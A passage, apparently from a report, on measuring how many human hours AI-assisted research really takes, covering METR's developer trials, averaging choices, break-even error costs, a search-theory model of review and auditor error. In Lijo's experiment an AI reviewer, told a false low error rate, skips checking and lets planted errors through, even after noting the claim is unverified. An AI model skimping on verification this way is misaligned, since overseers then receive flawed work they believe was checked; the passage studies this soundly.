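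Interruptions can take up more of a person's time than the minutes spent handling them. If an agent needs a one-minute approval every ten minutes, a stopwatch records six minutes of supervision in an hour, while METR's windows could record 60. The researcher should count the six minutes plus the time it took to get back into other work, or the whole hour if the interruptions made other work impossible.

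Work at night or on weekends counts like any other work. A timesheet that covers only contracted hours will miss someone approving an agent's next step by phone at 11 p.m., but the session log will have the timestamp. People on call should record only the time they spend responding as hours worked, and list their on-call hours separately, because a process that needs someone available all night depends on people even when nobody calls them.

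### A minimal log sheet

For most groups, a log sheet that people fill in as they work is enough, as long as someone occasionally compares it with the session logs. METR's 20% threshold is a reasonable point to ask what went wrong. Labelling a few screen recordings can then show whether people are confusing review with verification.

The sheet has headings for set-up, supervision, waiting, review, verification, repair and writing up, and a separate one for time spent understanding a result already known to be true. Failed candidates stay on the sheet. In this invented example, the first four rows cover the hour with four agents.

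| Date and time | Person | Candidate | Activity | Minutes | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Dec, 09:00–10:00 | Researcher 1 | A | Supervision | 25 | Corrected the choice of data |
| 3 Dec, 09:00–10:00 | Researcher 1 | B | Supervision | 15 | Rewrote the prompt |
| 3 Dec, 09:00–10:00 | Researcher 1 | C | Review | 10 | Read the draft and rejected it |
| 3 Dec, 09:00–10:00 | Researcher 1 | D | Supervision | 10 | Approved the plan |
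| 3 Dec, 10:00–10:10 | Researcher 1 | A | Waiting | 10 | Did no other work |
| 3 Dec, 14:00–15:30 | Researcher 2 | A | Verification | 90 | Reran the analysis without the agent |
| 3 Dec, 22:40–22:50 | Researcher 1 | B | Repair | 10 | Fixed a wrong unit from home |

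## Estimating how long the work would have taken without AI

A log sheet can show how many hours people spent on a result with AI, but not how many hours the work would have taken without it, because nobody did the work that way. Asking the same researcher to repeat the task without AI wouldn't help, since they would already know the answer. A second researcher wouldn't know the answer, but might be faster or slower for reasons unrelated to AI.

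The time that work would have taken without AI has to be estimated indirectly. A research group can randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and compare the average times. It can also look up how long similar work took before it had AI, or ask experts how long the work would have taken without it. Random assignment is the most reliable of these methods when people cooperate, but they have become less willing to.

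### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports METR's randomized trial of the AI tools available between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on issues (bug reports, feature requests and similar jobs) in large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The issues took them about two hours each.

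Developers first forecast how long each issue would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported how long they spent on each issue, including time on any changes a reviewer asked for. They completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

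Because chance decided which issues were done without AI, those issues show roughly how long the others would have taken. The two groups could still differ in difficulty by luck, so METR adjusted for the developers' forecasts:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

Here T is the time an issue took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The effect of AI on completion time, e^β − 1, was 0.19, so issues took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

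Neither the developers nor the outside experts METR consulted had expected this.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the work | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimates after the study | 20% shorter |
| Forecasts by 34 experts in economics | 39% shorter |
| Forecasts by 54 experts in machine learning | 38% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

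Even after doing the work, the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. They were better at judging which issues would take longer, with a correlation of 0.59 between forecast and actual time for issues done without AI. This suggests it is better to ask people how long a task would take without AI than how much AI speeds them up.

METR also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, covering 29% of the time developers spent on the issues. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it, and they were idle somewhat more often. The recordings also helped to rule out some mistakes in the trial. Developers used AI in only three of the 54 recordings of issues where it was not allowed. On the recorded issues, the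 slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports.

METR found evidence that five things contributed to the slowdown. Developers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew their code well. The projects were large and complex, averaging more than a million lines of code. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the projects.

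The 19% figure is now out of date, because much stronger models have replaced the ones in the trial. METR warned at the time that the result might not hold for later models or for people working on unfamiliar code. The trial is still good evidence that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI is saving them time.

### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, judged the trial's data an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. METR (2026) estimated from more than 800 tasks that AI shortened completion time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). Neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

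The main problem was selection. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, so the average left out the 90% saving on those issues.

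Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. In the first trial, the numbers of unfinished issues were nearly equal, with seven assigned to be done without AI and six with it. METR thinks the estimates from the second trial are probably too low. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models seem to speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

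A re-analysis of the data by the blogger TFD, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), supports the idea that the missing tasks matter. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers held back more tasks of that kind, the average speed-up would fall. The data can't show how much AI would have shortened the tasks they never submitted.

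Becker and colleagues considered several other designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to take part. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would make developers less selective about their tasks, but would put off even more of the people who rely on AI. Giving everyone the same task would prevent anyone from choosing an easier one.

METR has since piloted a version of this design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

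A trial that compares two AI models doesn't measure how long the work would take without AI. In principle, researchers could estimate that time by linking a series of such trials back to a model that had been compared with no AI, and multiplying the speed-ups. If people worked twice as fast with that model as without AI, and 1.8 times as fast again with its successor, the combined speed-up would be 3.6 times. But the tasks would have to be comparable across all the trials, and each trial would add error.

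METR notes in its trial paper that developers who use AI for a long time may get worse at working without it. A future trial could then find a large speed-up partly because its participants had become slower without AI. An account should therefore specify whether its unaided time is for people who now use AI but have it taken away, or for people who have always worked without it.

### How the choice of average changes the headline

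Even with sound data, a speed-up can be stated in more than one way. Lijo distinguishes three summaries, all based on how long tasks take with and without AI. The mean of ratios divides one time by the other for each task and averages the results. The geometric mean ratio averages the logarithms of those ratios and converts the average back to a ratio, which for two tasks means taking the square root of the product of the two ratios. The ratio of means divides the average time with AI by the average time without.

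Suppose a short task takes one hour without AI and two with it, while a long task takes ten hours without AI and five with it. The ratios of time with AI to time without it are 2 and 0.5.

| Summary | Calculation | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | (2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25 | AI takes 25% longer |
| Geometric mean ratio | √(2 × 0.5) = 1 | AI makes no difference |
| Ratio of means | (2 + 5) ÷ (1 + 10) = 0.64 | AI saves 36% of the time |

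The first two summaries give both tasks equal weight, while the ratio of means gives the long task ten times the weight of the short one. An account of human hours should use the ratio of means, which Lijo also recommends, because it shows what happened to the total. The geometric mean ratio is more useful for describing a typical task.

METR's 19% slowdown is based on a ratio of geometric means, because the trial's analysis used the logarithm of time. When Lijo calculated the ratio of arithmetic means from the same 246 issues, again adjusting for the forecasts, the slowdown was 24%. Without the adjustment it was 34%, a figure METR also reported. By chance, the issues on which developers could use AI were harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the rest.

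In the two-task example, the summaries differ because AI helps more on the long task. Lijo found little evidence of this in METR's data. Instead, completion times varied more with AI than without it, and a few very long times raise an ordinary average more than a geometric one. For the returning developers in the second trial, the saving is 18% or 25%, depending on the summary used.

The number of developers also affects how uncertain the estimate is. Lijo used a method designed for small groups and obtained a confidence interval for the 19% increase in completion time that runs from 0.2% shorter to 42% longer. Unlike METR's interval, it just includes zero.

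The mean of ratios can't be calculated from METR's data at all, because it requires both times for the same issue, and each developer did each issue only once. For the same reason, the trial can't show on what share of issues AI helped. Suppose four issues done without AI took 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours, and four similar issues done with AI took 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 hours. The average is 20% longer with AI, but the individual effects depend on how the unseen times match up:

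| Time with AI | Unaided time if AI never helped | Unaided time if AI usually helped |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 2.5 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 4.5 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |

A randomised trial produces the same data whether AI slows down work on every issue, as in the middle column, or speeds up three of the four and does badly on the other, as in the last column.

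Lijo used a formal version of this argument and found that METR's data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues. Accounting for sampling error would widen this range. A laboratory therefore needs more than a trial of this kind to support a claim that AI speeds up most of its research tasks.

### Past work and expert estimates

Comparing new work with past work doesn't require anyone to stop using AI, but much else may have changed in the meantime. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that a line of code was as good and as concise as before.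 Others at METR disagree with the analysis.

The assumption about lines of code is weak because AI can write longer code that does the same job. Counts of code changes have the same problem, since a developer can split one change into several. METR's first trial avoided this by having developers define each issue before random assignment determined whether they could use AI on it.

A comparison group can account for some of the other changes. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared how firms changed after adoption with how firms that adopted at other times changed over the same period, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. This removes trends that affect all the firms equally, but not a change that arrives with the AI, such as a new manager who also reorganises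 the team. Chen and Stratton found that coding became more productive but that software output didn't rise to match, partly because code review became a bottleneck. Using the gain in coding to estimate the time saved on finished software would therefore give too high a figure.

A research group with only its own records can compare its AI-assisted projects with past projects of similar scope, done by people with similar experience, including projects that failed. If its best staff did the past projects and its newest staff are doing the AI-assisted ones, the comparison will understate the time saved.

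When there are no suitable records, groups usually ask experts to estimate the time. Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026) did this in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* for CoDaS, a system of AI agents that searches data from devices such as smartwatches for possible signs of disease. Fifteen experts reviewed AI-written manuscripts based on three datasets and estimated how many person-days the equivalent work would take by hand, from preparing the data to writing the paper.

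The experts' 34 responses ranged from 5 to 90 person-days, with a mean of 37 and a median of 40. Writing the paper, building the statistical models and preparing the data each accounted for between seven and eight days of the mean. Some of the variation may come from differences between the datasets, or between the experts, who had anywhere from 0 to 19 years of research experience. But an 18-fold range is wide enough to reverse a conclusion about whether AI saved time. If a team spent ten person-days supervising, reviewing, verifying and repairing an AI-produced analysis of this kind, it would have lost five days by the lowest estimate, saved 27 by the mean and saved 80 by the highest.

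The mean is also an estimate for finished work. The reviewers said that if they revised a CoDaS manuscript, they would keep only about 57% of it on average, and most wanted the findings confirmed in an independent group of patients or volunteers before publication. Crediting CoDaS with all 37 days would therefore include work that people still had to do.

CoDaS runs for 6 to 8.5 hours on each dataset. Assuming eight-hour days, dividing the experts' mean by that running time would give a speed-up of about 35 to 49 times. Kim and colleagues warn against treating this as a productivity ratio because it compares human labour with machine time.

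Groups can make expert estimates somewhat more useful by asking several people separately, before any of them know how long the AI-assisted work took, and by including a few past projects whose real duration is on record. If the experts guess twice the true time for those projects, their other estimates are probably too high too. The group should then use the full range of estimates in the calculation, as in the example above, because a mean of 37 looks far more precise than the answers it came from.

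### Results that no person would have produced

For some results, it makes little sense to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Agents wrote a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in Lean that is so long that it is hard to imagine anyone writing all of it by hand. A person could produce other results without AI, but they would not be worth the effort. Developers in METR's second trial said that with agents they took on different kinds of tasks, choosing ones that suited the AI.

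When work would not have been done without AI, the account can give a range for the benefit instead of a single figure. Suppose such a result took two hours with AI and would have taken 20 without it. The AI didn't free 18 hours, because nobody was going to work them. The result was presumably worth at least the two hours people spent on it, but less than 20, or they would have done it by hand. The benefit is therefore between 0 and 18 hours, assuming they could judge the result's value and had 20 hours available.

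A record of failed attempts can give a lower limit on how long the work would have taken without AI. If a researcher worked on a problem for 15 hours before giving up, and a colleague later solved it in five hours with AI, the AI-assisted work was at least three times as fast as that researcher would have been. This limit is harder to find for a famous problem, because the number of years it stayed open doesn't show how many hours people spent on it.

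The group loses a central estimate because it can't include "more than 15 hours" in an ordinary average. Leaving the problem out would understate the AI's contribution, much as the missing tasks did in METR's second trial.

The group can time people on a similar but easier task that they are able to finish. For the Poincaré proof, it might ask several mathematicians to write a much shorter proof in Lean and measure their hours per thousand lines. This produces real data, but the speed-up applies only to the shorter proof. Scaling the hours up to the length of the original would assume that difficulty is proportional to length and that a person would have needed as many lines as the agents did. It would also leave out whatever made the original too hard for people to attempt.

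The group can make no speed-up claim and report the human hours it spent, its yield and its failures, leaving the unaided time blank. Readers can then see how much human work the result needed, but they can't tell whether AI saved any time, and the result can't be included in any average speed-up. For a result far beyond anything people have done, this is usually the best choice, because estimates from the other two methods would mostly reflect their assumptions.

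## Counting the errors that reviewers miss

A research group can lower its reported hours per result by checking less. In the invented batch of 20 candidate findings, reviewers spent two hours on each candidate, and the total came to 22 hours per valid finding. Suppose they spend one hour on each instead and miss three of the 15 false ones. The group still spends four hours repairing every finding that passes, so the total falls only from 110 hours to 102. But it reports eight findings, three of them false, at under 13 hours each, and its apparent speed-up over unaided work rises from 1.8 to 3.1 times.

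The group has saved eight hours and released three false findings. If each one later takes more than 2 hours 40 minutes to deal with, more time will be lost than the shortcut saved. The loss won't appear in the group's log sheet, because the people who lose the time may work somewhere else, and only a count of escaped errors would reveal it.

### Pricing an escaped error

Lijo proposes comparing work done with AI to similar work done without it on two measures. The first is the time saved per task, from receiving the task to handing it over. The second is excess escaped errors, the share of finished tasks that contain an error with AI minus the share without. An error is anything the person who commissioned the work would send back, such as a wrong figure or an invented citation. An independent auditor looks for these errors in finished work of both kinds without knowing which used AI.

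Dividing one quantity by the other gives the break-even error cost:

break-even error cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks. Over 100 tasks, people save 1,800 minutes and have three more errors to deal with, so AI saves time overall if each extra error wastes less than 1,800 ÷ 3 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, later on. A mislabelled axis might waste a few minutes, while a false finding that another laboratory uses to plan an experiment could waste months. Lijo leaves this estimate to the reader, who knows the stakes.

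Unaided work contains errors as well, so the difference can go either way.

| With AI, the work is | Escaped errors | When AI pays |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | No more than without AI | Whatever an error costs |
| Faster | More | If an error costs less than the break-even |
| Slower | Fewer | If an error costs more than the break-even |
| Slower | No fewer | Never |

The error count is usually the less certain input. If the true excess is between one and five errors per 100 tasks, the break-even point in the example is between 360 and 1,800 minutes. Narrowing that range takes a lot of auditing. A group would need to audit roughly 1,000 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%.

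### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

Few published studies report both time and errors in a form that allows this calculation. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports both for a 2023 experiment with management consultants from Boston Consulting Group. In one part, 373 consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the answer. The researchers chose the task because GPT-4 handled it badly without guidance.

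| Group | Average time | Correct | Break-even error cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% | |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% | About 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and advice on prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% | About 47 minutes |

For the last group, the saving was 11.5 minutes and the excess error rate was 24.5 percentage points. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong recommendation took less than about 47 minutes (11.5 ÷ 0.245), which is not much longer than the whole task took without AI. Sampling error in the excess error rate alone puts the break-even point between about 33 and 83 minutes. Even 83 minutes is very little time to catch and undo wrong advice to a chief executive about which brand to back.

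The group given advice on prompting saved more time but also gave more wrong answers. If only time were counted, that group would have looked the best of the three, with a 30% saving.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues had graders who did not know the right answer score each consultant's recommendation for coherence, out of 10. The two groups with GPT-4 averaged 6.9 and 7.3, compared with 5.9 for the group without it. AI users scored higher even among consultants whose recommendation was wrong, so a reviewer who judges a report by how well it argues is more likely to pass a wrong answer written with AI than one written without it.

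These figures come from consultants using the April 2023 version of GPT-4 on a task chosen to be too hard for it. On the experiment's other tasks, which suited GPT-4, consultants with AI worked faster and produced better work. The experiment can't show how often people make mistakes with the models of late 2026, but the same calculation works for any model.

### How much checking is worthwhile

Reviewers don't know which drafts contain errors, so they have to decide when to stop looking. Lijo models this decision with search theory, which began as US Navy research in the 1940s.

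In the model, a draft has a probability q of containing one error that matters. If the error is there, finding it takes κ minutes on average. The chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

In Lijo's example, κ is five minutes, so a reviewer finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. The reviewer finds 63% of the remaining errors in each further five minutes, so checking brings diminishing returns.

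An error that the reviewer finds takes 10 minutes to repair, while one the reviewer misses takes up 600 minutes later, so finding an error saves 590 minutes. The reviewer should keep checking as long as another minute saves more than a minute on average. The first minute finds an error with a probability of about q/5, so it saves about 590 × q/5 = 118q minutes on average. That exceeds one minute only if q is above 1/118, or 0.85%. If the AI makes errors less often than that, any checking takes more time than it saves on average. In general, the threshold for q is κ divided by the minutes saved by finding an error.

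Above the threshold, the value of another minute falls as the search goes on, because a draft that has survived ten minutes of checking is less likely to contain an error than one nobody has read. The best time to stop is

V = κ × ln(q ÷ threshold)

With Lijo's numbers, this formula gives the following results.

| AI's error rate | Time spent checking | Errors found | Drafts with an escaped error |
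|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | None | 0.5% |

The reviewer always stops checking when the remaining risk of an error falls to 0.85%, a threshold set by the cost of checking and the cost of an error. Lowering the AI's error rate from 30% to 1% therefore shortens the review but does not reduce the errors left in the finished work. Those errors decrease only once the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, when the reviewer no longer checks at all.

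Fewer errors escape when they are easier to find. If an agent supplied sources and tests that cut the average time to find an error from 5 minutes to 2.5, the rate of escaped errors would halve, to 0.42%. For a model with a 10% error rate, checking time would also fall, from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. A laboratory that wants fewer errors in its results may therefore gain more from clearer evidence for each claim than from a more accurate model.

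This assumes that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate. Suppose the true rate is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%. The reviewer checks for less than a minute, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. The time sheet shows about 12 minutes saved per draft, but the extra errors waste 46 minutes, for a net loss of about 34. The opposite mistake, believing the error rate is ten times its true value, wastes only seven minutes on unnecessary checking. A group that is unsure how reliable an agent is therefore risks losing less time if it assumes the higher error rate.

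### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

The rate of escaped errors staying constant depends on the detection curve being exponential. Lijo also tried curves on which the chance of finding an error in the next minute rises or falls as the search goes on. With those curves, the rate of escaped errors changes as the AI improves, and a tenfold improvement no longer removes a fixed amount of checking time.

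The model also assumes that the reviewer commits to a checking time in advance. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error found, an error remains in 0.60% of drafts when the AI's error rate is 30% and in 0.84% when it is 2%, so the more accurate AI leads to slightly worse finished work. Other simplifications are that a draft has at most one important error, that repairs never introduce new ones and that reviewers raise no false alarms.

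The conclusion about trust holds for any detection curve. A reviewer who overestimates the AI's accuracy spends no more time checking than one who knows its true error rate, and misses at least as many errors. The size of the loss still depends on the curve.

The assumption most likely to fail in a laboratory is that the reviewer cares about all 600 minutes, because much of that time is lost by whoever uses the result. If the reviewer counts only a tenth of it, finding an error seems to save 60 − 10 = 50 minutes, and the threshold rises from 0.85% to 10%. By that calculation, a sensible reviewer would stop checking an agent that is wrong one time in eleven (about 9%).

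Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. Workers choose whether to do a task themselves, delegate it to AI and check the output, or delegate it without checking. Each choice has different consequences for the institution than for the worker. Huang and colleagues find that workers can switch abruptly from one choice to another, so two people with almost the same skill at spotting errors may behave quite differently. A laboratory may therefore see no gradual decline in checking to warn it. Better AI can lower the value of some people's work to the institution, even if nobody is biased or careless, because not checking has become the best choice for those workers.

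### How many audits it takes to drop review

Under Lijo's model, a group can drop review once the AI's error rate is below the threshold, but this is difficult to prove. If the error rate were exactly 0.85%, the chance of auditing k drafts and finding no errors would be (1 − 0.0085)^k, which falls to 5% when k reaches 352. A group therefore needs 352 audited drafts without an error before it can be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold. Dividing three by the threshold gives approximately the same number.

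If one of the drafts contains an error, the group needs about 560 audits in all to reach the same confidence. The drafts must also involve the same kind of task, and the group must do a new set of audits for each new model because its error rate may differ. For the group with 20 candidate findings, 352 audits at two hours each would take 704 hours, more than six times as long as the whole batch. Few research groups produce that many similar results, so most can't show that review is unnecessary. If they skip it, they take on verification debt as soon as anyone relies on the results.

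Lower stakes make the requirement easier to meet. In one of Lijo's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 short financial briefs without an error, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. At the costs he had set, an error rate of 4.5% would have been low enough to skip review, and about 67 clean audits would have established that. An AI reviewer had also checked every line of 20 of the 140 briefs and corrected nothing.

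### An AI reviewer given the wrong error rate

Lijo also tested whether overrating an AI leads to less checking. He used an AI reviewer because he could control both the true error rate and what he told the reviewer about it.

Each draft brief gave three figures for each of three companies, taken from their filings for the quarter that ended in June 2026. Lijo put one wrong figure into some of the drafts. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a filing at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes, and saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

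Twelve of 40 drafts (30%) contained a wrong figure. The reviewer checked the same 40 drafts under three sets of instructions.

| What Lijo told the reviewer | Briefs with an escaped error |
|---|---|
| The true error rate, 30% | 0 of 40 |
| An error rate of 3% | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| An error rate of 3%, with a warning to treat such claims as unverified | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

When told 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft on average, and in 29 of the 40 reviews it made none. Using the time values in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes per draft but added 0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes for escaped errors. The warning made little difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

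Whenever the reviewer looked at a line that would have exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so all the missed errors came from reviews in which it looked at no such line. The false error rate made the reviewer look less often, but didn't make it worse at recognising an error.

The reviewer departed from the model in two other respects. Lijo's formula predicts that checking time rises gradually with the error rate, but in a related test 96% of reviews made either no lookups or all nine. The model also always leaves some risk of a missed error, whereas a full check let no errors through, because the brief had only nine figures and the nine lookups covered them all. Many research results can't be checked this completely, since nobody can list every way an argument might fail.

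The experiment can't show how people behave, because it tested one model that had been given exact costs in minutes and an exact error rate. People who review research rarely have either. They also get tired and may care about more than time. The drafts were short and the errors were planted, so the 22.5% is not an estimate of how often errors go unnoticed in real reviews.

Studies of people show a similar pattern, with another kind of failure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants do programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, failed visibly, or had a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some made only generic checks. Others had evidence of the defect but misread it, which never happened with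 Lijo's AI reviewer. Giving people more time to check may therefore not be enough.

In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one of 12 regular AI users said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A reviewer in Lijo's model behaves the same way as trust rises, though the interviews can't show whether the trust was misplaced.

People may not check an AI's wrong answers any more than its right ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw answers without any sign of the AI's uncertainty checked both about equally. When the AI indicated how uncertain it was about an answer as a whole, participants reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, which still left about half the wrong answers without a search.

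Requiring people to approve each step doesn't guarantee that they check it. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, built a literature-review system that stops until a researcher approves each main stage. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of 63 participants reported high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked. Participants who trusted the summaries more tended to expect larger time savings. These are first impressions, and Islam and colleagues did not measure whether anyone missed an error.

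### Auditors make mistakes too

The measured number of excess escaped errors depends on how many errors the audit catches. If an auditor misses half the errors in both AI-assisted and unaided work, the measured excess is half the true one. In the first example, it would fall from three errors per 100 tasks to 1.5, and the break-even cost would double to 1,200 minutes, making AI look more worthwhile than it is. If more coherent surrounding text also makes errors in AI-written work harder to spot, the auditor will miss more of them and the bias will be larger.

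One way to measure what an auditor misses is to plant errors and see how many the auditor finds. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), peer reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts, and training helped little. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors.

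AI auditors can find more errors, at least when the errors are visible on the page. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so combining different systems works better than repeating one. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

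An AI audit costs little to run but can take a person many hours to check. The best system in Litvak's test cost about 30 cents per paper and produced 512 comments on the ten papers. Litvak did not check how many were correct. At five minutes per comment, checking them would take a person more than four hours per paper.

A group can use planted errors to adjust its error count for those the auditor missed. If an auditor catches 60% of planted errors and finds 12 real ones, the true number is probably nearer 20. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and most systems caught more of the blatant ones than the subtle ones. A group that plants obvious mistakes will therefore overrate its auditor. No adjustment can account for a kind of error that the auditor never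 finds.

Different auditors can also reach very different counts for the same work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a five-country study of AI-written clinical notes in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. The same auditor should therefore check both unaided and AI-assisted work, because a group that used clinicians for the first and the automated reviewer for the second could find a fourfold difference where none existed.

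Blind audits can also be less accurate, because they usually have to leave out records of the work that would reveal whether AI did it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports a test by Luo and colleagues in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in the methods of AI-produced research. Their judgements were 53.7% accurate with only the manuscript, little better than tossing a coin, and 81.5% accurate with the records as well. A group can audit everything blind, then audit a smaller sample with the records to estimate how much the blind audit missed.

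Unaided work needs the same scrutiny, because published research often contains errors. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers reviewed 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published papers on AI. They confirmed 263, or more than four per paper, and found that the other 53 were false alarms.

False alarms matter more as real errors become rarer. The experts in *EduPanel* wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs. An auditor with the same false-alarm rate would report about 35 errors in 352 perfect drafts, so the group could never show that review was unnecessary. Someone therefore has to confirm each reported error before it is counted.

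Sometimes the auditor's reference answer is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems and their solutions, all supplied by experts. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, at first appeared to have got several wrong. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answers to those problems turned out to be right. After the corrections, its final score was 49 out of 50.

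If Chandra and colleagues had trusted the original solutions, they would have attributed several times as many errors to Astra as it made. But they re-examined problems where the expert and the agent disagreed, and that method can't uncover problems on which both made the same mistake. For a sample of results that pass the audit, a group can ask a second person to work out the answer without seeing the expert's or the agent's. These hours count as verification even when the AI turns out to have been right.

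## How verification work can use up the time AI saves

An agent can produce 20 candidate findings almost as easily as five, but someone has to check all 20, and the benefit depends on how many prove valid. In the earlier invented example, a research group spent 110 hours on 20 candidates and got five valid findings, or 22 hours per finding. Writing that calculation as a formula shows how much checking can grow before AI stops saving time.

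### A formula for hours per result

Suppose a group asks for N candidates and has a yield of y, so that yN of them prove valid. Every candidate takes its share of the set-up, plus time for specifying, steering and reviewing, but people repair only the valid ones:

total hours = N × (set-up + specifying + steering + reviewing) + yN × repair

Dividing by the yN valid results gives

hours per result = (set-up + specifying + steering + reviewing) ÷ yield + repair

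In the example, 20 hours of set-up come to one hour per candidate, so the calculation is

(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 2) ÷ 0.25 + 4 = 22

At a yield of 25%, the group handles four candidates for each valid finding, so every extra hour of review per candidate adds four hours to the cost of a result. Suppose review takes four hours instead of two, perhaps because the agent's arguments have become longer or its mistakes harder to see. Each finding then takes

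(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 4) ÷ 0.25 + 4 = 30

hours, and the speed-up over 40 unaided hours falls from 1.8 to 1.3 times. Someone who counted only the successful candidates and left out the set-up would get 9.5 hours and a speed-up of 4.2 times. That is how a large apparent gain can hide a small real one.

The gain disappears when hours per result equal the unaided time. Solving for the yield at which this happens gives

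break-even yield = hours per candidate ÷ (unaided hours − repair)

With two hours of review, this is 4.5 ÷ (40 − 4) = 12.5%. With four hours, it is 6.5 ÷ 36, or about 18%. At the original yield of 25%, the group could spend up to 6.5 hours reviewing each candidate before AI stopped saving time.

| Yield | Two hours of review per candidate | Four hours of review per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 hours per finding (3.1 times as fast) | 17 hours per finding (2.4 times as fast) |
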